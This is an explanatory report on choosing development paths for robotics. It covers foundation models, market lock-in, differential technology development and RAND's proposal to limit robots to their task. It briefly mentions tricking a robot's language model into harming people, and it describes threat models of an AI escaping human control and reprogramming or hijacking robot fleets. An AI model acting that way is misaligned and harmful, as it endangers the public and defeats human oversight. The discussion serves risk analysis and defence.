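# Choosing development paths for robotics to avoid harmful outcomes

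## What choices are there in how robots are developed?

A robot is a machine that moves under computer control, usually with sensors that measure its position and surroundings. Most robots at work today are industrial arms that repeat a scripted motion, such as welding the same joint on thousands of car frames or carrying vials between two fixed points in a pharmaceutical plant. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, defines an autonomous robot as a system that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts without human control. The large majority of industrial robots in service do not meet this definition. Embodied AI is a broader term for any AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, vehicle or drone.

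Engineers can develop robots in very different directions. A development path is one possible sequence of designs, capabilities and uses that a technology could go through. Early choices matter most if one design later becomes so common that it is very hard to abandon, which economists call lock-in. Several such choices in robotics are now open at once because engineers have changed how they build a robot's "brain".

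### From separate programs to one model

For decades, engineers built the software for autonomous robots as a chain of separate programs. A perception program turned camera images into objects with positions. A planning program searched for movements that would reach the goal without hitting anything, and a control program converted those movements into motor commands, correcting them many times a second. When the robot dropped a cup, an engineer could look for the program that had failed. But each new object or job needed new engineering, so robots gained one narrow skill at a time. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), the founding paper of the nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), gives as examples a program that stitches wounds and another that climbs stairs.

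A robot foundation model replaces most of that chain with a single large AI model, which turns an instruction and camera images into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from huge quantities of pictures and text, and so can tell a mug from a bowl. People then steer robots by remote control through many tasks, and the developers train the model on the recordings until it reproduces the movements. One popular method reassigns the least-used entries in the model's vocabulary to stand for movements, so that the model produces an action the same way it produces a word. Other designs add a smaller network for smooth motion, or train the model to predict upcoming video frames along with the movement. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a video-predicting model built for a contest in household tasks. The model generates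 about two seconds of motion at a time.

If such a model carries over what it learned from one task to the next, a new job needs an instruction and perhaps some extra examples instead of a new program. This makes general-purpose robots, meant for many tasks in many places, now look plausible. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which a broadly trained model with some extra training on each task matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks. They also warn that developers rarely test their robots on new objects or in new rooms, and that nobody should assume such transfer without seeing it. Among the household tasks they examined in February 2026, only laundry folding and tidying had shown it.

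In September 2026, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of whether GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model from OpenAI, could control a pair of simulated arms without first being trained for the work. At each turn, the model received three camera views and chose where the grippers should go. It succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials on the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of all 40 publicly listed robot models, though it also had written task descriptions that those models lacked. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% with the same controls. Astra's performance varied widely by task. It arranged digits into the largest number in 60% of trials, against 4.7% for the best rival, but built a tower of blocks in only 2%, against 78.7%. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey by the group Grid Robotics, describes the design that such results encourage, which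 is much like the old chain but with a far more capable planner at the top. A general model reasons about the task and calls on learned skills or tools, while faster programs underneath handle balance and fine control.

### How often the robots fail

Robots still fail often outside narrow jobs. He and colleagues entered the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 100 simulated household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. A run is a full success only if every condition of the finished task holds (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*). In 2025, when the contest had 50 tasks, the winning team, the Robot Learning Collective, fully completed 12.4% of runs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a 12% success rate on "real household tasks", apparently from the same result, although the tasks were simulated. In 2026, He and colleagues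 took second place with 41.2%, on twice as many tasks and under a tighter time limit, so a leading system now fails about six runs in ten.

Physical robots have similar success rates on different tasks. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports a 45% success rate for its model over 30 tasks on four types of robot. Scores depend as much on the benchmark's difficulty as on the model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists a score of 94.0% for an Astra-based system on one narrow simulated suite, but best scores of only 16.8% to 23.2% on three benchmarks that cover many kinds of task or require exploration. For comparison, roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse machines that handle goods succeed more than 99% of the time.

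### The main choices

Those warehouse machines are specialised. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks varied goods from storage pods at close to human speed, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Rivière and Denain found that the human shape is rarely the best one for industrial work. In *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Global Times, 2026), an engineer at the Chinese firm Robot++ says its magnetic wall-climbing robots grind and inspect a large spherical tank in four days, while workers need scaffolding and 15 days to a month. The case for general-purpose robots is much stronger in the home. A factory owner can arrange the building around a machine, but people at home buy new pans and move the furniture, and they don't want to retrain a robot each time.

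Makers and buyers also choose whether to arm a robot. A legged robot that can carry a camera over rubble can also carry a gun. Global Times (2026) reported that Chinese exporters will need licences to ship certain legged robots from 29 December 2026, because the machines have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Neither use requires a weapon, so a military robot may well be unarmed. If makers and buyers do arm a robot, they also choose between a weapon that an operator fires and an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

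Where a robot's computing happens determines who can control it after it is sold. A robot that depends on a distant server stalls when the connection drops, and large models are already slow. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that AI agents driving a real arm took about 30 minutes on tasks that a person finishes in 20 seconds. It also reports that collisions rose twelvefold in a test where the simulated world kept moving while the model computed its response. Both problems push developers to put the computing on board, but this makes oversight harder. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user, whereas a model inside the robot, PAISI argues, is easier to hack or strip of its safeguards. Developers can also split the work between the robot and a server. The American humanoid maker Figure, for example, has connected its robots to OpenAI's models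 for understanding and planning.

Developers can build a home robot as a plain tool or give it a face, a voice and a manner that invite affection. China's industry ministry is seeking comment on a mandatory standard for humanoids that would bar them from encouraging emotional dependence. According to Global Times, the standard would also let users switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch.

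Whether a robot replaces workers or assists them is the hardest of these choices to determine from the machine alone. Vulcan works in a zone without people and requests help when it can't handle an item. Stretch works among people, and an employee has to bring it to each container. Either robot could eliminate jobs or only take over the heavy lifting, depending on how the employer reorganises the work around it.

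### Who influences them

By PAISI's count, private investors had put more than $18.7 billion into companies building robot foundation models and humanoids by mid-2026, while dedicated funding for the safety of those models was close to zero. About $10.8 billion of the investment went to firms oriented toward humanoids, so investors already favour one development path. In China, the state funds the industry, organises it and sets its rules. Li Biao (2026), in *今年我国人形机器人整机产品产量预计将突破10万台*, reported that the government has created a 60-billion-yuan national fund for the AI industry. The industry ministry is also speeding up trials of humanoids in more than 300 settings, including warehouses, restaurants and homes, and plans to publish a guide to the country's humanoid standards.

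Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Regulators decide which robots may be sold and who pays for the damage they cause. Armed forces order military robots, and other buyers, from Amazon to households, shape the development of other robots through what they buy.

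So far they have bought few humanoids, though the number is growing fast. Estimates of the world total for 2025 are around 15,000. TechNode (2026) reported research firm Omdia's estimate of 13,000, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2025) gave 16,000, and CGTN (2026) reported research firm IDC's estimate of 18,000. CGTN put revenue from those 18,000 robots at $440 million, or roughly $24,000 each.

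The figures for 2026 agree less well. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026) reports a ministry official's statement at a briefing that China alone produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and expects to pass 100,000 by the end of it. Yet *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (The Standard, 2026) gives Counterpoint's count of just over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the same six months, and *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (WAM, 2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's count of 19,100. Unsold stock, robots that makers keep for gathering training data, and looser definitions of "humanoid" could each explain part of the gap. However, a Chinese industry committee has described the 40,000 as "shipments", which contradicts both firms' counts.

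The firms also disagree about what the robots are used for. Counterpoint Research (2026) assigned more than 60% of shipments to entertainment, performance, data production and research, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Smart Analytics Global put "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%. These categories may overlap, since a robot that dances at a shop opening could count as either entertainment or commercial use. On Counterpoint's breakdown, the typical humanoid of 2026 is used for performance or research, and the contest over factory and household work has barely begun.

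### Which outcomes count as harmful

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper that catalogues a broad range of risks. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published a version titled *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*. The paper reviews research and law and includes no original experiments. It sorts the risks into four groups, then judges how well existing rules cover each risk for three related technologies: classic robots, autonomous vehicles and software agents.

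| Group | Risks | Example | Where rules are largely missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate harm; accidents | An attacker tricks a robot's language model into ramming people | Nowhere |
| Informational | Loss of privacy; misinformation | A home robot films rooms that no fixed camera covers | Misinformation from autonomous vehicles |
| Economic | Job losses; inequality; concentration of power | Owners of robots no longer depend on workers | All three risks, for all three technologies |
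| Social | Bias; unclear liability; opaque decisions; emotional attachment; society-wide change | A surgical robot removes a healthy organ and nobody is clearly liable | Attachment and society-wide change, for all three technologies |

A harmful outcome of robot development is therefore any physical, informational, economic or social harm. Perlo and colleagues deal mainly with civilian machines, so the physical group has to be extended to include deaths and injuries caused by armed robots. The grouping is valuable because it does not equate harm with malfunction. As Perlo and colleagues point out, the economic damage may come from robots that work too well.

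Of the 36 judgements behind the last column, 16 record a significant lack of rules, and 15 of those concern economic effects, attachment or society-wide change. More law covers physical safety than any other area, and the comparison of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom in this area is largely about who is liable for an accident. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal entity, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, that takes the driver's legal place while the car drives itself. Many EU countries rely on product liability instead. German law still treats the human as the driver if the car may ask that person to take over, and makes the vehicle's keeper strictly liable at the next level of automation. American regulators had proposed a programme in which approved makers would disclose how they train and oversee their vehicles. The EU's Machinery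 Regulation of 2023 covers a wider range of robots and requires safety testing before sale.

EU and UK data-protection rules require a legitimate purpose for collecting data, but they are hard to apply to a robot that films everyone it passes in the street. Perlo and colleagues found that laws such as Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 and the American WARN Act give displaced workers only limited protection.

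The team found gaps even in the better-covered areas. There is no process for certifying robots that move around homes, schools and shops, and few benchmarks measure whether these robots are safe. Rules on monitoring robots after sale are vague. The team calls the EU's record-keeping rules contradictory because the Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep safety data for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months. But a maker that keeps the data for a year would seem to satisfy both.

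To address these gaps, Perlo and colleagues recommend that governments fund safety research, especially benchmarks. They also want governments to certify robots before public use, with stricter tests for riskier machines and a public document stating how the maker trained the robot and where it may operate. They want industry to update its standards faster than legislators can change the law, and to add "black box" recorders for accidents. In May 2025, ISO announced plans for a humanoid standard. Perlo and colleagues also call on lawmakers to settle who is liable when no human is in control, draft income support for displaced workers, consider taxes to counter the concentration of power, and ask whether some areas of life should be closed to robots.

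Perlo and colleagues accept that demand from buyers and safer language models could both help make robots safe, but argue that neither is enough, because companies racing to sell may cut corners and a fault during surgery can kill a patient however well the underlying model behaves in conversation. A weakness of the proposed measures is that most of them test or insure robots that someone has already decided to build, or compensate for harm those robots cause. Only the research money, the taxes and the closed areas would do much to change which robots get built.

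## Can the direction of a technology be chosen?

Research money, taxes and closed areas can steer robotics only if people can still choose where it goes. Technological determinists doubt that people ever have much choice. They think a technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it, as American cities did when they spread out around the car. Social determinists think society decides what becomes of a technology. They can cite nuclear power in the United States, which much of the public turned against after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

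The historian Thomas Hughes thought each view was right about a different stage. While a technology is young, the people who build and buy it can still redirect it. As it grows, it gains factory owners, trained staff, suppliers and political allies who all have reasons to keep it on course. Hughes called this resistance to change "technological momentum". In 1969 he traced it in the German chemical industry, which had learned to make ammonia by reacting gases at high pressure, then used the same skills to make methanol and finally petrol from coal. By the early 1930s oil was so cheap that making petrol from coal made little commercial sense. IG Farben, which had invested in the process, turned to the state for help, and in 1933 the Nazi government guaranteed a price for its petrol.

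### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and by the time those consequences are plain, control is "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the consequences are hard to know early because designs are still changing, and effects appear only when people use the products widely and arrange their lives and businesses around them. For example, nobody can yet observe how ten million affectionate home robots would affect their owners. Once that many are in use, the makers will have profits to defend and many of the owners won't want to give up their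 robots.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and easy to undo, and keeping several designs available so that nobody depends on just one. He drew on cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle to identify signs that a technology will be hard to reverse: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. A single robot arm shows few of these signs, but a robot foundation model shows more because training it is expensive and thousands of machines may come to rely on it. The model's maker can correct a fault in all of those machines with one software update, but owners who object to the whole design can't easily switch to another.

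Collingridge also described how forecasts can fulfil themselves. Energy planners expected demand to rise and built power stations to meet it, consumers got used to the plentiful supply, and demand rose. The same could happen with humanoids if investors and governments build factories because of large sales forecasts and then look for places to put the machines. He thought competition made the problem worse, because rivals who share one picture of the future try to perfect the same design and stop exploring others.

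*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. At least in robotics, the timing is less simple than the dilemma suggests, because warehouse arms are mature while home humanoids have barely arrived, and each new generation of either gives buyers and regulators another chance to intervene. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology affects or give them real influence.

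### How a market locks in

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how chance can lock a market into one technology, even an inferior one, that is then hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes and subsidies. An earlier version of the model, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), needs only a few assumptions. Two technologies compete to replace an outdated one. Each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because experience leads to better versions. Two equally common types of buyer prefer different technologies. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each buys whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment.

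Suppose buyers with varied work value a general-purpose robot at 10 and a specialised one at 8, while buyers with a single job value the general-purpose robot at 8 and the specialised one at 10. Each sale of either kind adds 0.1 to that kind's value for every later buyer. At first all buyers choose the kind that suits their work, so each sale raises or lowers one kind's lead over the other by one, as if by the toss of a coin.

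Single-job buyers start out seeing an advantage of 2 in the specialised robot, but each sale by which general-purpose robots lead reduces that advantage by 0.1. The advantage disappears when the lead reaches 20. Above 20, single-job buyers also buy general-purpose robots, so the lead can only grow and the market is locked in. The same happens in reverse if specialised robots get more than 20 sales ahead.

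From an even start, this takes 441 sales on average, and the two kinds are equally likely to win. But if a government orders ten general-purpose robots before anyone else buys, they win about 74% of the time.

A late push is much more expensive:

| Lead of general-purpose robots | Subsidy per specialised robot that wins back single-job buyers | Subsidy per specialised robot that wins every buyer | Total cost of bringing the lead down to 20 |
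|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Just over 0.5 | Just over 4.5 | About 21.5 |
| 50 | Just over 3 | Just over 7 | About 166.5 |

Winning back the single-job buyers only stops the lead from growing on average, because the other half of the market still buys general-purpose robots. To shrink the lead, the government has to win over every buyer. It can lower the subsidy as the lead falls, but doubling the lead from 25 to 50 still raises the total cost almost eightfold. This spending only reopens the market, and if the subsidy stops at a lead of 20, general-purpose robots will still win about 98% of the time. If the government keeps paying the full subsidy of 7, every buyer chooses a specialised robot until the market locks in to that type. Arthur concluded more generally that small subsidies do not bring back the excluded technology, while large ones drive out the dominant one.

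These calculations are a reason to act early, as the research organisation RAND has urged for robots. The difficulty is Collingridge's other problem, that nobody knows during the first few sales which robot deserves help. Arthur suggested paying for exploration of promising but unpopular designs. He also considered giving pioneers a patent right to compensation from later users, but saw that rivals would get round a narrow patent and that a broad one would keep others from exploring.

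Economists disagree about how often real markets behave this way. Arthur's examples include petrol cars, which gained a small lead over steam cars in the late 1890s and never lost it, and the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes arranged in the 1870s to stop typewriter bars from jamming. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence that another keyboard was better was weak. Railways are a stronger example. *Path dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, notes that a track gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines use it, whatever the gauge's engineering merits.

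Arthur's result also depends on the gains from adoption continuing to grow. If they level off, both technologies can survive. The market tends to be shared too if a popular technology drives up the price of its own inputs, which could happen with robots because they need motors, chips and skilled installers.

In robotics, the gains from each sale probably differ between designs. Specialised robots start far ahead. China alone installed 295,045 industrial robots in 2024, according to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), while estimates of worldwide humanoid sales in 2025 are below 20,000. But improvements in older automation mostly stayed within one application, since a company learns little about picking fruit from making welding arms. Makers of general-purpose robots hope to reuse models, software and data across all applications. If they can, each general-purpose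 sale will add more value than each specialised one, and the current lead of specialised robots will protect them less than its size suggests. Liu treats these economies of scale as a possibility that the industry has yet to demonstrate.

### Putting protection first

Another option is to change the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called this differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He doubted that a ban could stop anything with large commercial potential, but thought people could affect how fast each technology develops. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he used the idea to ask whether advanced AI should come before or after other powerful technologies.

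Bostrom has also conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. This is a kind of determinism about the long run, but Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that the order in which capabilities arrive would still matter. If vaccines had come before long sea voyages, for example, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

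Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the idea for research funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies in *Differential technology development* (2022). They advise looking at a whole portfolio of technologies, delaying or halting those that raise a particular risk and favouring those that lower it. They sort the technologies that lower the risk into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. The definitions and established examples below come from Sandberg, who worked with Sandbrink and colleagues; the robotic examples are illustrations.

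| Class | How it reduces risk | Established example | Possible example in robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology | Locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons | Joints that cannot press hard enough to injure |
| Defensive | Limits the damage without changing the risky technology itself | Seat belts and airbags | Nets that catch hostile drones |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels | A tank-inspecting crawler in place of a general-purpose robot |

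The boundaries between the classes are blurred, since carmakers build seat belts into their cars. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), kept the classes but changed the name.

A simple calculation shows why timing could matter. Suppose that a new kind of robot brings a 2% chance of disaster every year until protection exists. If the protection comes five years after the robot, the chance of a disaster before then is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If it comes two years after, the chance is 1 − 0.98², or 4%. In this calculation, the gap could be shortened with the same result either by funders bringing the protection forward three years or by regulators delaying the robot three years.

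In practice, a three-year delay means three years without the robot's benefits, and it works fully only if every developer complies. It may also postpone the protection, because engineers need working robots to test safety measures. If each year of delay sets the protection back six months, a three-year delay leaves a gap of three and a half years and a 6.8% chance of disaster.

Developing the protection sooner avoids these drawbacks, but funding doesn't guarantee that anyone will invent it, and it may work badly. If it prevents only half of the disasters, a 1% yearly risk remains. Over the robot's first 20 years, the total chance of disaster is then 22.3% with a five-year gap and 19.9% with a two-year gap. With perfect protection, the figures would be 9.6% and 4%, so in this case how well the protection works matters more than when it arrives.

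Solar power is Sandberg's best evidence that people can speed up a technology they have chosen. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. The gains from adoption that can lock a market into an established technology helped the newcomer in this case. But buyers and funders had to persist for decades, and the price of electricity gave them an obvious measure of success. Robot safety has few agreed benchmarks, so it is harder to tell whether funding improves it.

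Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his more political version of the idea d/acc. According to the news site Unchained, the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and the "acc" for acceleration. Buterin distrusts plans to save the world by giving a few people extreme and opaque power, so he favours technologies that let many people protect themselves. In January 2025, as Bitcoinist reported, he wrote that accelerating good technologies was not enough, and also called for liability rules and regulation.

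Investors have shown some interest in defensive technology. The podcast 80,000 Hours promoted an Entrepreneur First programme that pays founders of companies in this field a stipend for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. Such sums are unlikely to change which technologies arrive first, because they are small compared with the $18.7 billion that PAISI counted in private investment in robot foundation models and humanoids.

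### Giving a technology up

Others want people to give up some technologies altogether. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for such "relinquishment" in his 2000 *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, proposing that people stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines would one day copy themselves, so that a single mistake could spread without limit.

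The best-known recent calls to pause or ban a technology concern AI in general. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports building it.

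In the risky robot example, a six-month pause lowers the chance of disaster from 9.6% to 8.7%, provided that work on the protection continues. This is a small gain unless people use the pause to set up something more lasting. An open-ended ban, lifted only when there is proof of safety, closes the gap between the robot and the protection entirely if it holds.

Whether bans hold depends heavily on the technology. Sandberg finds they can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, for which there was little demand, and states banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle. The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code crosses borders easily. None of the bans Sandberg reviews was fully effective, and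 they restrained open research and business more than people who were already breaking the law.

By these criteria, bans and limits on robots would probably hold better for hardware, such as weapon mounts, than for software. A factory that makes thousands of humanoids is large and visible, but the model that controls them is a file that anyone can copy, and companies in many countries want it.

A partial ban can still be useful. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) criticises Bostrom for dismissing such bans, and compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. He adds that opponents of nuclear power seem to have prevented or delayed some reactor types without a legal ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

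Suppose four companies make the risky robot and each accounts for a quarter of the 2% yearly risk. If three of them wait three years and the fourth doesn't, the chance of disaster before the protection arrives is 5.4%. That is closer to the 4% chance if all four wait than to the 9.6% chance if none do. The risk would be higher if customers moved to the fourth company. The comparison also doesn't apply to the self-copying machines that Joy and Bostrom had in mind, because a single breach could end humanity. Today's robots don't copy themselves, so a partial ban on a dangerous type would probably still prevent some of the harm.

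### Competition, foresight and dual use

If a country restrains its robot makers, their customers may buy from foreign competitors instead. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that long rivalry between groups favours whatever makes them more competitive, regardless of its effect on human welfare, and that development can move to wherever oversight is weakest. A dangerous project may also go ahead because one well-meaning developer misjudges it. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging the project as safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%.

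Sandberg replies that the same arithmetic helps protective technologies. If ten funders each have a 10% chance of backing a neglected safety device, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it, and none of them has to persuade a rival first. This is the best reason to speed up protective technologies rather than delay risky ones, although someone still has to get the device into competitors' robots.

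Rivalry does not always lead to recklessness. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds off deploying until it catches up with the leader. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021) models developers in a race to market. Penalties that slow unsafe developers generally reduce unsafe behaviour, even when the penalties are not very efficient. Highly efficient penalties can suppress useful innovation where the risk of disaster is low compared with the speed gained. Both results are theoretical, and applying them to robot makers would require good estimates of hostility and risk.

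A harder objection to answer is that people are poor at foreseeing a technology's effects. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers used it for stealth bombers. Bostrom's 2002 paper itself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, because it might help against other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would list it now.

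Sandberg accepts that judgements made in advance about a technology's risks are often unreliable, but thinks they are easier when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. The purpose of a gun on a robot is obvious, but it is much harder to predict whether a warehouse robot will eliminate jobs. People can therefore judge some robots in advance and will have to watch what happens with others.

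Dual use is a problem even when everyone can foresee the uses. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which looks purely defensive but could tempt its owner to strike first, since the enemy could no longer hit back. In robotics, a machine that shoots down hostile drones without waiting for an operator protects the people beneath it, but it is also an autonomous weapon. Nielsen recommends that independent assessors from varied backgrounds regularly reconsider whether a technology should still count as protective.

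Sandberg advises favouring simple protections that act directly on the problem, such as a joint that cannot press too hard. He expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and unpredictable. This seriously limits it in robotics, because the direction of general-purpose robots is the least settled.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives another reason for pessimism. It argues that defensive technologies could prevent catastrophe on their own only if they worked in every area that matters, including against all weapons of mass destruction. But it grants that they may avert some risks. That is enough for most harms from robots. A device that prevents half of all crushing injuries is worth having even if it does nothing about surveillance or unemployment.

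### Noticing effects sooner

If people can't predict a robot's effects, they can still try to see them earlier. Liu describes the problem as governance lag, meaning that companies deploy embodied AI faster than public institutions observe and respond to it. He calls this a form of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than laws and institutions, and relates it to Collingridge's dilemma. He divides the lag into delays in seeing, acting and compensating.

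Governments are slow to notice how robots affect workers because they count jobs and robots but not tasks. When mobile robots take over carrying in a warehouse, the staff still pick, pack and check, so employment figures may not change while hours and wages fall. Governments are slow to act because labour agencies are organised around jobs and employers, and competition agencies around single markets, while robots depend on a chain of chip makers, model developers, robot builders and installers. Compensation is slow because most support starts only after a worker has formally lost a job.

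Liu proposes measuring each delay until, for example, an enforceable duty changes, a formal review begins or support reaches someone. A public statement or a preliminary consultation would not count as a response.

His remedies follow the same division. Large users of robots would regularly report which systems they run, which tasks those systems do and how working hours change. Each company in the chain would answer for the decisions it controls. When the reported figures crossed a set threshold, measures such as advance notice to workers, retraining or a competition review would begin, and a fund financed by employers or by a charge on deployment would support workers before they lost their jobs.

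Liu calls governance lag the biggest risk of embodied AI because, he argues, it determines whether anyone detects and limits the other harms in time. He concedes that it may not cause more direct harm than job losses do. His historical evidence is weak, as he partly admits. Unemployment in Germany more than quadrupled between mid-1929 and early 1932, to over 6 million people, but slow institutions were only one of several causes of the political collapse that followed. There is also little data on robots that run on general models, because few are in use. This lack of data supports his call for reporting, but it leaves open how large the problem will be.

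He illustrates the thresholds with a warehouse company. A review would start if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. It would also start if one platform controlled more than half of the automated work in a region. He stresses that nobody has tested these numbers and that companies may try to manipulate what they report.

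Even an honest company could stay below the first threshold for years. If its robots' hours grew by 19% a year and its workers' hours fell by 9% a year, then after four years the robots would be working twice as many hours, the workers would have lost nearly a third of theirs, and no review would have started. Regulators would have to add up the changes over several years to catch this.

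## Should robots be limited to what their task requires?

Reporting rules like Liu's take effect only once robots are at work. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) advise makers to act earlier, during design, by including only the hardware and software that a robot's job requires. They write about national security and most want to prevent a hostile takeover of many robots at once.

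### The threat

Vermeer and colleagues expect the spread of robots to converge with progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They count self-driving cars and drones as robots. They note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.

The paper's worst case involves robots that move around freely, handle objects skilfully and run a powerful AI model on board. An attacker finds a flaw that many of these robots share and sends them new instructions. Because the robots work out the details themselves, a small group could direct thousands of them. The paper warns that such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from an insurgency. The attacker could be a criminal, a hostile state or an AI that has escaped human control.

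The possible harms range from stalking with a hijacked drone to an attack on a whole region. In the most detailed scenario, robots and driverless vehicles carry explosives to fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work there, and the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity.

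Nobody has carried out an attack like this, and no fleet of AGI robots exists to hijack. The paper also stresses that robots will vastly outnumber the US federal workforce that has to protect the public, but this compares the number of robots worldwide with one country's staff. However, *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) reports that researchers found serious security flaws in the Unitree G1, a humanoid that some police departments use, and that attackers could exploit the same flaws in other units.

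### Three layers and one principle

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a pyramid. Safe design is the base. A robot should work safely around people, tolerate damage and software faults, and go to a safe place when it fails, such as the side of the road. A person should monitor the crucial points of any hazardous job. Security comes next, with physical barriers against tampering and protection against hacking. Law is at the top, for makers who ignore the other two layers. It includes liability, mandatory standards and bans.

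Legal restrictions would depend on the robot's capability and its setting. A robot vacuum cleaner needs few rules in a home and more on a military base. It should be banned from the Oval Office, where the risk of spying far outweighs the labour it saves. A more capable robot would face stricter rules in each setting. Vermeer and colleagues would ban only a few combinations throughout civilian life, above all robots that are armed, generally capable and run by AGI. They also suggest banning fully automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits don't justify the risk.

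Within these limits, they recommend least functionality, a principle from cybersecurity under which a system gets only the capabilities its task requires. A maker would start with the minimum and justify each added capability to a regulator. This favours specialised robots, because a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do far less damage than a hijacked humanoid.

Specialisation could also stop one flaw from affecting every robot. Suppose a million robots share a single design, and each year there is a 2% chance that someone hijacks them all. If they were instead divided equally among ten unrelated designs, each with its own 2% chance, the expected number of hijacked robots would still be 20,000 a year, but the chance of losing the whole million at once would be practically zero. Attackers would, though, hijack at least one of the ten fleets in about 18% of years. The benefit disappears if the ten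 designs run the same foundation model or rely on the same update service, since one attack could then reach them all.

### The sample policies

The paper offers nine policies as examples:

| Policy | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Keep AGI out of robot controllers and use narrow AI instead | A general AI using the robot's body in ways its owner forbids |
| Stop AGI from building or downloading controllers without human approval | An AI reprogramming robots for its own purposes |
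| Block wireless reception except from authorised sources | Hijacking while the robot is working |
| Limit speed, range of motion and torque (turning force) | Collisions, pinching and broken objects |
| Install updates only at authorised wired charging stations | Malicious updates, and faulty ones that take effect during a task |
| Require a secure wireless link for authorised human controllers | A faulty or hijacked robot that nobody can redirect |
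| Require receivers for keep-away signals | Drones flying near aircraft, or robots approaching refineries and fuel stores |
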